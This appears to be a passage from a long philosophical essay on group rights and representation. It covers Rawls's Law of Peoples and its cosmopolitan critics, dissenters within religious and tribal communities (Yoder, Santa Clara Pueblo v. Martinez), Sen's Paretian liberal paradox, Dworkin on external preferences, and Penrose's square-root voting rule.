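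Rawls says plainly that a decent hierarchical society does not treat its own members justly as free and equal citizens, so the shorter list of rights does not mean he thinks justice requires less for people who live in close communities. He uses the list to limit outside interference. If a society secures those rights and meets the other conditions, outsiders may not use force, sanctions or diplomatic pressure to make it more liberal. So when Rawls moved from representing citizens to representing peoples, he also changed the question from what a society owes its members to what foreigners may demand of it.

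### The cosmopolitan objection

Cosmopolitans hold that individual human beings, wherever they live, are the ultimate units of moral concern. Several philosophers who admired Rawls's domestic theory wanted him to extend it on that basis. According to the entry *Charles Beitz*, Beitz, an American political theorist, proposed two ways to do this in 1979. If the parties represent states, they will insist on some redistribution of natural resources, because no society deserves to have more of them than another. If they instead represent all the individuals in the world, they will choose a global version of the principle that inequalities must most benefit the least advantaged.

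The philosopher Thomas Pogge also supported a global original position. In *Rawls and the Global Original Position*, Chen (2023) quotes Pogge's view that nationality is "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender and social class. If the veil hides people's class because nobody chooses the one they are born into, it is hard to see why it shouldn't hide their country.

Rawls imagines two societies that each satisfy his principles of justice internally, although the poorest people in one are worse off than the poorest in the other. Suppose a transfer between the societies could improve the position of the worst-off people while leaving both societies just. Cosmopolitans have a reason to favour the transfer. Rawls's principles for peoples provide no reason for or against it, because their only goal is for every society to have just or decent institutions, and these two already do.

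Rawls defends this cut-off with another pair of countries, which start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later, the first is twice as wealthy. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first to support the second, since both peoples were free to decide. The example is persuasive if we think of a people as a single agent living with its own choice, but less so from the position of a child in the pastoral country, who had no part in the decision. Kreide points out that a similar appeal to effort and responsibility would count against the redistribution that Rawls supports within a society.

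The same worry applies to liberty. In a 1994 article, Pogge argued that anyone who accepts Rawls's domestic theory should want the global parties to represent persons. In a later article, which Jenkins quotes, Beitz objects that Rawls has to show that peoples have "independent ethical significance". Otherwise, he argues, there is no reason to base the principles on the interests of a people as a body rather than on those of its members. He also thought Rawls had settled the matter too early, because the parties in the original position should discover any good reasons to tolerate nonliberal societies, and the design of that position should not presuppose them.

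The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan made a related argument that Rawls is inconsistent. Rawls does not let a group within a liberal society use the law to impose its faith, however deeply its members hold it. But he asks liberals to respect a foreign government that does something similar. If the devout community had its own territory, consulted its groups and met the other conditions, liberal foreigners would have to accept the general rule there. A border would then determine whether outsiders could support a dissenter's claim to equal liberty.

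### Respect for peoples

Rawls thinks cosmopolitans assume what they need to prove. They argue that nonliberal societies fail to treat people as free and equal, and are therefore proper targets for some kind of sanction. Rawls accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows from it. Treating everyone in a global original position as a free and equal citizen would settle in advance that only liberal democracies are acceptable.

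Rawls also gives a positive reason for toleration. Belonging to a culture and taking part in its public life is good for people, and contempt from outside can damage both their own self-respect and that of their people as a whole. It may also cause bitterness that makes reform less likely. Rawls thinks that if liberal institutions really are better, liberals should be confident that a decent people will recognize this in its own time.

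Critics reply that a people can hardly demand equality with other peoples while denying it to its own members. Rawls answers that organisations with very different internal structures often deal with one another as equals. A government may consult the Catholic Church and the Congregational churches on the same terms, although only the first has a hierarchy. But the comparison is limited, because a Catholic can become a Congregationalist without leaving the country, while a member of a decent people who wants to live under another political system has to find another country that will admit him.

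Jenkins thinks Beitz misreads Rawls. On her reading, a society counts as a decent people only if it protects its members' basic rights, so their interests are part of the test for admission, and a people has no value apart from its members. She also argues that Rawls couldn't have used an original position of persons to decide whether liberals should tolerate other kinds of society. That device already contains a liberal conception of the person, so using it would be no more impartial than starting from a particular interpretation of the Koran.

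Her first point is correct but limited. The members' interests determine whether a people qualifies, but after that the parties consider only the interests of peoples, not an individual's further claims to equal liberty or a larger income. Beitz's question about why those claims should be excluded at that stage still needs an answer.

In a review of *The Law of Peoples*, Sellers (2000) objects that Rawls confuses peoples with the governments that rule them. A government that nobody elected has no authority to consent to anything on behalf of its subjects, so respecting the government is not the same as respecting its subjects. He thinks that liberal states should call such governments wrong even when it is prudent to leave them alone. But Sellers goes too far in claiming that Rawls believes all criticism is counterproductive. Rawls says that liberal peoples have every right to criticise decent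 ones, and that private citizens may raise money to promote liberal reform abroad. Rawls rules out pressure from governments, and thinks they shouldn't even offer subsidies as an incentive to liberalise.

Chen argues that cosmopolitans do not need such pressure either. They can use a global original position to work out what everyone is entitled to without concluding that liberal states should enforce it. Rawls tends to treat these two issues as one. Countries sign human rights treaties voluntarily, and the European Union sets conditions that countries can meet if they want to join. But Rawls's remarks about subsidies suggest that he might consider even the European Union's offer disrespectful if it were made to a decent people, because he does not want liberal governments to reward such a people for changing its institutions.

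### What each side has to assume

Cosmopolitans need the premise that every person has a claim to equal liberty, whether or not his own society regards him as free and equal. Many of them consider this obvious, but Rawls cannot simply borrow it from his domestic theory, because there he takes the idea of free and equal citizens from the public culture of democracies.

Chen tries to supply the missing premise by looking for the same idea in a global public culture. He finds it in the main documents of international law and in the constitutions of influential countries from different civilisations. This is some evidence that governments feel they ought to endorse the idea, but weaker evidence that people accept it, since a constitution can proclaim equality in a country where few institutions practise it. Chen also reports that Leif Wenar and Amy Eckert read global culture the opposite way.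 They point out that international practice has treated states or peoples as the main actors for over three hundred years, and that even human rights treaties depend on states to carry them out.

In *The Law of Peoples*, the essay he later expanded into the book, Rawls (1993) concedes that it is initially unclear whether to begin with peoples or with the whole world's population. He begins with peoples partly because they already exist as organised bodies and any workable principles must be acceptable to their considered opinion. That is a reason to consult peoples, but it does not show that their members have no stronger claims.

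Toleration is a form of respect for persons only if respecting a decent people is a way of respecting its members, so Rawls needs this further premise. It is plausible if most members accept their institutions and the consultation hierarchy conveys their views. Rawls builds both features into Kazanistan, where even the religious minorities are loyal. He also accepts that the premise could prove false in practice. He says that if history showed that hierarchical regimes always, or nearly always, oppress people and deny their human rights, the case for liberal democracy would be made.

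Even in Kazanistan, the premise fits some people better than others. A Muslim who is proud of his country may well feel insulted if foreigners demand that it change its constitution. His daughter, who wants to leave the faith and still hold public office, might welcome the demand. If the body that represents her group refuses to raise her complaint, the foreigners may be the only people arguing for the liberty she wants.

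## Who speaks for dissenters inside a group?

A daughter who wants to leave her family's faith may depend on someone who disapproves of her to pass on her complaint. This can happen in a liberal democracy too, wherever one person speaks for a household or a congregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts "something that is left out" among the basic components of political representation. A single speaker often leaves out the views of members who disagree with him, and an audience that hears only him can't tell how many do.

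### Heads of families

In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested thinking of the parties in the original position as heads of families. He wanted them to care about their descendants, so that they would not choose principles that sacrificed later generations. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that these heads would be men. She wrote that wives "go completely unrepresented in the original position" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

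The veil of ignorance answers part of this objection, because a party who doesn't know his own sex has no reason to favour husbands. Rawls found another way to protect later generations. In the revised edition, the parties can assume that earlier generations followed the principles they are choosing for later ones.

Real heads of families don't choose behind a veil of ignorance, and counting only their views can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose the 60 members of the devout community live in 15 households of four. The 12 dissenters live in 12 different households, and none of them is the head. The heads then support the internal rule, which penalises leaving, by 15 to 0. Requiring each head to follow the majority of his household wouldn't change the result, because every dissenter would lose by three to one at home.

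Okin objected that Rawls assumed families were just without examining what happens inside them. Rawls replied that his principles limit families from outside. Under them, wives have the same basic rights as other citizens, children have the protections due to children, and no relative may take these away. But the principles don't settle how a couple should divide the housework and childcare.

Rawls agreed that women have long done an unfair share of raising children. He thought the law should entitle a wife who does this work to an equal share of her husband's income during the marriage, and to half the increase in the family's assets if they divorce. He did not make clear whether she could enforce her share of the income while they were married, and if she can't, she may not get the money she needs to leave until after she has left.

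### Minorities within minorities

Communities that want to run their own affairs often argue that they need protection because the majority can always outvote them. The legal philosopher Leslie Green (1994) argues in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* that if being outnumbered gives a group a claim to protection, people outnumbered within the group have a similar claim against it. The 48 supporters of the devout community's rules are in both positions, because they are a minority of the 100 but can always outvote the 12.

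Autonomy can also make some members worse off. The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar developed this argument in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001). A state may let a minority run its own family law to protect it from the surrounding society. Rules about marriage and descent matter a great deal to the group's survival because they decide who belongs to it, but they often put the heaviest burdens on women. Shachar rejected the reply that a woman who wants her rights can always give up her culture, since she may reasonably want both.

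Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, also observes that family law is often what minorities most want to control. She cites Sebastian Poulter's survey of minority groups' legal claims in Britain. Most concerned inequalities between the sexes, including child marriage, forced marriage and biased divorce rules, while a few concerned other matters, such as motorcycle helmets for Sikh men. These disputes show that many of the people asking for protection from a group's customs were its own women and girls. They are not a fair sample of any culture, however, because customs that nobody objects to rarely reach a court.

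### Is freedom to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas agrees that groups contain people with different interests. He opposes giving groups special rights or subsidies, partly because their leaders may not speak for ordinary members. But he thinks the wider society should leave groups alone even if they treat their members illiberally. In his view, a group's authority is legitimate because its members are prepared to "acquiesce" in it, and their main protection is the freedom to leave.

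Kukathas doesn't assume that everyone values choosing their own way of life. He asks why a culture should be judged by its members' ability to choose if it does not regard that ability as important. This gives him an advantage over Rawls in dealing with a man who thinks that revising his faith would be apostasy. Kukathas only has to tell the man that nobody may force him to stay in the group, not that he has an interest in being able to revise his faith.

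Okin argues that if leaders and ordinary members have different interests, as Kukathas says, that is a reason to worry about leaving groups alone as well as about subsidising them. Members may acquiesce because they have no power or have learned from childhood to think of themselves as inferior. Kukathas would let a court annul a forced marriage if the bride appealed to the state, but Okin points out that her family has many ways to stop her from appealing.

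Outsiders can also be too quick to see compliance as submission. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves to school. They wanted to reassure their parents and to show white boys how they wished to be treated. An official who stopped them from wearing headscarves in order to free them would have overridden their own choice.

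Okin seems right that acquiescence is a poor test, since a contented member and a frightened one may behave the same way. But her argument does not show that the state can tell them apart. Freedom to leave appears to avoid this difficulty by letting each member decide, so it matters a lot who is able to leave. Okin later argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the women who most need to leave are often the least able to.

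In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) accepts that the scope of a right of exit depends on the group, the surrounding society, and the role and status of the person who wants to leave. The remaining dispute is largely about whether anyone owes help to a person who is legally free to leave but unable to do so.

### What leaving requires

A member who is really free to leave needs at least four things:

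- **Knowledge.** She has to know that she may leave and be able to live outside. The lack of education does not always fall on women. Okin reports that Ultra-Orthodox boys in Israel learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic, while girls get a broader education because they will have to support their husbands' religious study.
- **Money.** Families in some immigrant communities take girls out of school to marry, which reduces what they can earn. A group that owns everything in common can leave a departing member with nothing. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled Hutterites a share of their colony's assets.
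- **Somewhere to go.** A family may disown a daughter who disobeys, and the society outside may not welcome her. Laurie Olsen's study of a Californian high school, which Okin cites, found immigrant girls contending with racism from the majority and with patriarchal rules at home.
- **No loss of children.** A mother who will lose custody if she leaves is hardly free to go, and custody is part of the family law that many groups want to control.

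Even someone who has all four may want to stay and change the group. Each dissenter who leaves makes this harder for those who remain. If 11 of the 12 dissenters left, the last one would face 48 supporters alone. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists have offered women too narrow a choice between exit and state intervention, because these theorists overlook how the state helps make women vulnerable within their groups.

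### Three Amish children

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) concerned three fathers who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. Two belonged to the Old Order Amish and the third to the Conservative Amish Mennonite Church. Wisconsin required children to attend until they were 16. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15, and Vernon Yutzy was 14. A county court fined each father $5.

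The fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory attendance could do Amish children great psychological harm and would ultimately destroy the Old Order community as it existed in the United States. The state accepted that the fathers were sincere.

The Court ruled for the fathers. It held that only a state interest of the highest order could override the free exercise of religion, and that one or two more years of school would add little for children who already had eight. It treated the case as being about the parents' religious freedom and said the children were "not parties".

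Frieda was the only one of the three children to testify, and she said that her religion was her only reason for not going to school. Neither side called Barbara or Vernon, so Justice William Douglas agreed with the Court about Frieda's father but dissented about the other two fathers. He wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear the children before granting an exemption, since a child might hope to become "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer". He did not think it would be hard to ask every school-age Amish child in the state, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256.

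The majority answered that Wisconsin had never accused the fathers of overriding their children's wishes, and it declined to decide such a case. This was a fair description of the lawsuit. The fathers were defending their own right to direct their children's upbringing, and the state claimed the power to enforce school attendance whatever the children wanted. Neither argument depended on what Barbara or Vernon thought, so nobody asked them. Frieda did testify, but her answers are hard to interpret because she was 15 and being questioned at her father's trial.

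Some Amish young people did leave. Douglas cited a 30 per cent loss of members in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. These figures are evidence that an eighth-grade education doesn't make leaving impossible, but they don't show how those who left fared, or how many others would have gone if they had felt able to earn a living outside the community.

### A mother who wanted to stay

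Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, an Indian tribe in New Mexico, did not want to leave her community. In 1939, the Pueblo adopted an ordinance that denied membership to the children of women who married outside the tribe, but not to the children of men who did. Martinez married a Navajo man in 1941. According to *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, the couple had eight surviving children, none of whom the Pueblo would admit.

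The children grew up on the reservation, but they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office there. When their mother died, they would have no right to inherit her home or stay on the reservation. Martinez tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule, and when that failed, she and her daughter Audrey sued the Pueblo and its governor, Lucario Padilla. They relied on the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws.

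The governor and the tribal council spoke for the Pueblo. The Pueblo's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the council had authority over membership, and that the ordinance put an older custom into writing and was essential to the tribe's cultural and religious heritage. The District Court had acknowledged that the written rule was fairly recent but found that it reflected traditional patriarchal values. The Court of Appeals disagreed. It thought the rule was too recent, and too poor a test of who was culturally a Santa Claran, to justify the discrimination.

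In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the tribe was immune from the suit and that the Act did not let Martinez sue the governor in federal court, so it did not decide whether the rule was fair. Congress had allowed federal courts to review only whether a tribe was detaining someone unlawfully. Other complaints had to go to the tribe's own courts and institutions, because outside review would weaken its self-government. The Court had reason to be careful, since tribal self-government is older than the Constitution and Congress has the power to abolish it.

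Although Martinez had a full trial, the District Court left the question to "the people of Santa Clara", who would have to live with the decision every day. Her children would have to live with it too, but the membership rule kept them from voting for anyone who might repeal it. Salkin notes that a representative's role is more formal when accepted rules settle who belongs to the group. In Santa Clara, the authorities whose rule Martinez challenged also decided who belonged. A right to leave would not have helped her, because she wanted the Pueblo to admit her children.

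### Three remedies for the 12

Suppose the devout community's members alone vote on its internal rule, and a delegate then casts all the community's votes on the general rule, which would make everyone keep the community's day of rest. The 12 dissenters could have their own representative, a veto over rules that bind them, or a guarantee that they can leave.

| Remedy | Internal rule | General rule |
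|---|---|---|
| None | Passes, 48 to 12 | Passes, 60 to 40 |
| Second representative | Passes, 48 to 12 | Fails, 48 to 52 |
| Veto | Blocked | Blocked |
| Guaranteed exit | Unenforceable | Passes unless at least 10 of the 12 leave first |

Okin recommends something like the second representative. She argues that women should take a full part in negotiations about group rights, especially young women, because older women often help enforce the rules. The 48 lose bargaining power under this arrangement. With 60 votes they could pass the general rule alone, but with 48 they need three allies. They have little ground to complain about losing 12 votes that they were casting against the voters' wishes.

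They might more reasonably complain that outsiders are splitting the community. That is a serious worry for a small minority that may need to present a united front against a hostile state, but less so for a community with 60 of the society's 100 members.

A second representative could also hide disagreement among the 12 dissenters he speaks for. The literary theorist Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objects that Okin's own accounts of migrant minorities are "monolithic", even though they distinguish men from women. Similarly, if seven of the 12 want milder rules and five want to leave, their representative may speak only for the seven. The 12 would also need to choose him by secret ballot, or they would have to identify themselves to the people they fear.

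A veto protects the 12 better, but it lets a fifth of the community overrule the rest on anything from dues to the school timetable. The 48 could also demand the same power over laws that bind them, including a law that keeps their children in school. The 48 would give up much less if the veto covered only penalties for leaving.

The seemingly milder solution of exempting objectors works badly for the internal rule. The rule penalises only people who leave, so if all of them can claim exemption, it penalises nobody. The community could instead require objectors to register when it adopts the rule. That would exempt the 12 current objectors, but not a supporter who changes his mind ten years later.

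With a guaranteed exit, the 48 lose the internal rule and some money. Suppose each person who leaves needs 10 units to start again. If all 12 go, the total is 120 units, or 2.5 each if the 48 pay it and 1.2 each if all 100 people share it. Sharing seems better, because a community that had to pay for every departure would have another reason to keep its members from leaving. Departures could also threaten the community's language, which needs 45 speakers in the earlier example. It would survive if all 12 dissenters left and stopped speaking it, but not if four of the 48 did the same.

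Schooling would probably be a greater sacrifice for the 48 than any of this. Children can't leave later unless they learn how to live outside, and nobody knows in advance which of them will want to. The guarantee therefore has to cover the supporters' children too. The Amish fathers feared this kind of schooling, and Hostetler's testimony suggests that some communities might not survive it. A compromise may require less sacrifice. Before the Yoder trial, the fathers' lawyer proposed a plan already in use in Pennsylvania, under which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and studied subjects such as English and mathematics. Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected it because it was not "substantially equivalent" to the education in local schools.

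The 12 dissenters have the strongest claim to a guaranteed exit, because without one they risk a penalty whenever they speak up. But a guaranteed exit would do little for a dissenter who loves the community and wants to change it from within. She also needs the second representative, and she may need the narrow veto on the internal rule, where her side loses by 48 to 12.

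## What happens when the values of different groups are added up?

The dissenter's side loses by 48 to 12 because every member of the community has one vote and the larger number wins. Other methods would give more weight to people who care more, or treat each community as a single voter. Whoever designs the method also has to decide which wishes to count. The 48 supporters of the general rule want other people to keep a holy day, and some philosophers think such a wish should carry no weight.

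### Two readers and one book

Economists normally assume that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better for society. They call this the Pareto principle. Liberals assume that each person should have the final say over some private matters, such as what he reads. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Amartya Sen, 1970) showed that these two ideas can conflict even in a society of two people.

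Sen's example has a prude, a lewd reader and one copy of a novel, which Econlib identifies as *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The two people rank the possible outcomes as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

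A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these rankings. The prude thinks the book will do less harm in his own hands than in the lewd reader's. The lewd reader would enjoy the book but would enjoy corrupting the prude more.

Now suppose that society lets each man decide about his own reading and also respects unanimous preferences:

1. If the lewd reader leaves the book alone, the only question is whether the prude reads it. That is the prude's business and he would rather not, so nobody reading beats the prude reading.
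2. If the prude leaves the book alone, the only question is whether the lewd reader reads it. He wants to, so the lewd reader reading beats nobody reading.
3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd reader, so the prude reading beats the lewd reader reading.

These results form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another one beats it. If each man does as he likes, the lewd reader ends up with the book, although both men would have preferred the prude to have it. If society follows their unanimous preference, the prude reads a book he hates and the lewd reader, who would enjoy it, goes without.

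Sen thought this second result illiberal and concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) reports that the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson from similar conflicts. They argued that anyone who cares about fairness for its own sake must sometimes favour laws that make everybody worse off, and that this is a reason to judge laws by people's welfare alone.

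Chang thinks that liberals can keep both ideas if rights are alienable, meaning that holders may give them up. The philosopher Allan Gibbard had published a formal version of this solution in 1974, which Karni discusses in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (1976). Roughly, a person waives a right when using it would lead to an outcome he likes less. The prude has the right not to read the book, but if he refuses, the lewd reader will read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least, so he waives his right and reads it himself.

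The deal would be hard to enforce. Once the prude has the book at home, he would rather leave it unopened, and the lewd reader would rather borrow it, so somebody would have to supervise what both men do in private. The solution also depends on each man giving up only his own right. A delegate who traded away the rights of 60 people would need more justification than the approval of 48 of them.

Redefining freedom doesn't seem to remove the conflict. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List, 2004) finds a version of it in the republican account of freedom, roughly freedom from other people's arbitrary power. Mapping Ignorance describes a more recent proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even if each person describes the same events in his own way. A devout man may see a closed shop as obedience to God while its owner sees a day's lost takings, but recognising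 both descriptions would not guarantee a way to resolve the conflict.

A simpler solution is to ignore what each man wants the other to read. That leaves only the prude's wish to avoid the book and the lewd reader's wish to read it. Both get their wish if the lewd reader has the book, and the cycle disappears.

### The case for ignoring external preferences

Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are about one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people receive. The same vote can express either kind. In an example from Dworkin that Chang quotes, a white applicant might want a law school to exclude Black applicants because this improves his own chances, or because he despises them.

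Dworkin thinks utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats them as equals. It weighs everyone's preferences on the same scale and adjusts only for their strength. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, he imagines a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want officials to count her preferences twice. A constitution that gave Sarah double weight would plainly be unequal. But if officials follow a neutral constitution and count her admirers' wish along with everyone's other preferences, she will still receive much more than she otherwise would.

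Dworkin then considers a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian official believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so he must regard the Nazi's theory of justice as false and try to defeat it. Dworkin thinks the official contradicts himself if he also tries to satisfy the Nazi's wish as energetically as any other.

Harsanyi's chooser behind the thin veil averages everyone's satisfaction, but according to Chang, Harsanyi too came to exclude some preferences, namely antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one man cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi still counted the spiteful man as a member of the moral community, but held that the hostile part of his personality "has no claim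 for a hearing".

This excludes less than Dworkin's proposal does. A supporter of the general rule may love his neighbours and want them to keep the holy day for the sake of their souls. His wish is external but not malicious, so Harsanyi's reason for excluding malice does not apply to it. But Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including kind ones.

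The exclusion can reverse a decision. In one of the earlier examples, opponents would lose a total of 71 units under the general rule, while its 48 supporters would lose 2 units each, or 96, if it were rejected. Adding up the losses therefore favoured the rule. Suppose that only half a unit of each supporter's loss concerns his own life, perhaps because he wants a quiet street on his holy day. If the rest is excluded, the supporters' total loss falls to 24 units, which is less than the opponents' 71, so the rule is rejected.

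Nobody can tell these motives apart by looking at a ballot. Dworkin would therefore give people rights that protect some choices from majority decisions. He proposes a right to moral independence, under which nobody may lose a liberty just because officials or fellow citizens think his way of life ignoble or wrong. Where motives are mixed, he would permit restrictions that do no serious damage to the people they affect. A ban on noisy deliveries during the holy day might pass this test, but closing the shop of a man whose faith requires him to work that day would probably fail it.

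American courts have sometimes refused to act on other people's prejudices. Chang cites *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because of her interracial remarriage. The Court accepted that the law may be unable to control private biases, but said that it may not give them effect.

### What the exclusion leaves out

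The 48 already keep the holy day themselves. They want the general rule to bring about a society that honours God, and Dworkin would ignore this external preference. Hart objected that leaving out people's external preferences looks like undercounting them. Dworkin had called including such preferences "double counting", but Chang points out that only someone who has already decided that these preferences should not count would find this phrase persuasive.

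Non-individualists also object to where Dworkin draws the line between personal and external preferences. Chang notes that he never specified what counts as a "good" that someone can want for himself. If a person's satisfaction at how others behave is such a good, every external preference becomes a personal one. Dworkin must therefore have meant something narrower, perhaps only a person's own physical experiences. An adherent of ubuntu would hardly agree that his kin's conduct lies outside his own life. A man who wants to speak his community's language with his neighbours wants something for his own life that he can't have without them.

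One reply is that the exclusion of external preferences applies to liberals too. An individualist who is indignant about the internal rule, which will never affect him, has an external preference. So does someone who wants everybody to live under Rawls's principles. But liberals lose less by the exclusion, because the count still includes people's wishes to leave a faith or open a shop, while no personal preference can substitute for the wish that the whole society honour God.

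Another reply is that the exclusion need not apply to how believers live their own lives. Dworkin would have ignored even some personal preferences that people hold for moral reasons, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang thinks this goes too far, because a planner who ignored the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling would have a reason to discourage them from doing it. In Chang's version, a conviction counts in full when it guides someone's own life and is ignored only when that person wants to impose it on others. Believers' wishes to fast, worship and rest on their holy day would then count in full.

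Dworkin's argument about contradiction is weaker than it looks because, as Chang observes, a utilitarian can consistently think a theory false, try to talk people out of it and still count their satisfaction while they believe it. But the utilitarian then becomes partly a "political pollster", who makes some people worse off to satisfy views he thinks are mistaken.

Dworkin also admits that his argument doesn't apply to a "thin" theory about how to choose a constitution. At that stage, officials could give equal weight to the Nazi's preferred constitution and the utilitarian's without contradicting themselves. People who choose principles for a divided society are choosing something very like a constitution, so they would need another reason to ignore external preferences, such as Rawls's conception of citizens as free and equal.

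Some believers would object to any such sum, because they do not regard God's command as one preference among others. Counting their conviction as 2 units of disappointment misrepresents them almost as much as leaving it out. The philosopher Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, thought it "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to treat another person's judgment about social welfare as an ingredient in his own. If Barry is right, the 48 should argue for their conviction, so that others can answer it, and it should not be counted in the sum.

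### Four ways to count 100 people

Suppose now that everyone's vote counts, whatever the motive. The result still depends on who casts the votes. In the table below, each representative follows the majority of his group.

| Method | For the general rule | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 48 | 52 | Fails |
| Each representative casts one vote per member | 60 | 40 | Passes |
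| One vote per group | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| Each group's vote has the weight of the square root of its size | 7.75 | 8.64 | Fails |

As before, the rule passes in the second row only because the devout community's representative casts the 12 dissenters' votes for it.

Voting through groups can also let a minority pass a law that most people oppose. If each representative casts one vote per member, 31 of the 60 devout people can pass a law that the other 69 people in the population oppose, because the majority within the group decides how all 60 votes are cast. If each group has one vote, 16 individualists and six members of the minority faith are enough, a total of 22 people, because they form majorities in two of the three groups.

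### Penrose's square-root rule

The square-root weights come from the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he proposed his rule in 1946 for the General Assembly of the United Nations. Later writers applied it to the European Union's Council of Ministers, where each government votes on behalf of a whole country.

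Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same chance of affecting the final decision, whatever the size of his country. That chance depends on two probabilities:

- Within a group, one member's vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, the probability of this in a group of n people is about √(2/(πn)). It falls as the group grows, but slowly: in a group four times as large, each member has half the chance.
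- In the assembly, the representative's vote matters only if it changes the outcome. The probability of this is his voting power.

A member's overall chance of deciding the result is his chance of deciding how his representative votes, multiplied by the representative's chance of deciding the final vote. To make this overall chance equal for everyone, a representative's power must rise with the square root of his group's size, because each member's influence within the group falls at the same rate. A country with 16 times the population of another should therefore have four times its power.

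### Weight and power

Penrose's argument concerns power, but a constitution assigns weight, the number of votes a representative may cast. Power and weight can differ greatly. If the devout community's representative has 60 votes and the other two have 30 and 10, the devout community's representative wins every vote and the others have no power.

The square-root weights are about 7.75, 5.48 and 3.16, which add up to 16.39. No group has more than half of this total, but any two groups together do. All three representatives therefore have equal power, although one has more than twice the weight of another. On yes-or-no questions, this system always gives the same result as giving each group one vote.

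The next table gives each person's chance of deciding the outcome, if everyone votes by tossing a coin and another coin breaks any tie.

| Method | Devout member | Individualist | Member of the minority faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 vote directly | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Representatives with weights of 60, 30 and 10 | 10.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Representatives with square-root weights | 5.1% | 7.2% | 12.3% |

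The square-root weights don't give people equal power here because the society has too few groups. Leaving exact ties aside, when three representatives decide by simple majority, either one of them decides everything or any two can win. Neither arrangement gives all 100 people equal power.

The rule works better in larger assemblies. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* discusses Penrose's claim that, under certain conditions, the ratio of two voters' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of voters grows. Penrose gave no rigorous proof, and the paper proves only some special cases.

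Power also depends on the quota, the share of the total weight that a proposal needs to pass. If the society of 100 kept its square-root weights but raised the quota from half to 60 per cent, the individualists and the minority faith could no longer win together, because they have only 53 per cent of the weight. The devout community would therefore have a veto, and it could still win with either of them. In a union with many members, power matches weight most closely at a quota of about 1/2 + 1/√(πM), where M is the number of members, or 61 per cent for 27 members. But a constitution-maker may also care about how easily the assembly can pass laws, or how simple the system is to understand, and *Penrose’s Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* treats the choice of quota as essentially political.

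### When members of a group think alike

Penrose's calculation assumes that people vote independently, but members of a religious community often vote alike because they share a faith. If 60 people each voted by tossing a coin, 48 or more would favour the rule less than twice in a million trials. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that measures of voting power depend on a statistical model of how people vote, even though they may look like mathematical definitions.

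The weights can depend on whether the members of a group make up their minds independently. If each member votes as if by tossing a coin, the typical gap between the two sides grows with the square root of the group's size. In a group of 60 the gap would be about eight votes, whereas the devout community splits by 36. If the members of each group follow the same preacher or newspaper, the gap grows roughly in proportion to the group's size. A large group's representative then has far more net support than he would if members voted independently, and there is a case for giving him a weight closer to the group's full size.

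*The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) studies such cases with models that physicists developed to describe how the tiny magnets in a material influence one another.

A defender of the square root can answer that a constitution should not depend on how people happen to vote today. Życzkowski and a colleague describe the voting power in Penrose's law as *a priori*, meaning that it measures a voter's potential influence under the rules alone. This resembles a veil of ignorance, since the designer sets aside what he knows about each group's opinions. This approach makes sense for an assembly of countries whose internal politics change from one issue to the next, but less sense for faiths, whose members belong largely because of what they already believe.

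### How much should a group count?

If equality is a relation between individuals, a group should have no weight apart from its members. A direct vote is the simplest way to achieve this, and Penrose's rule is meant to approximate it when people have to act through representatives.

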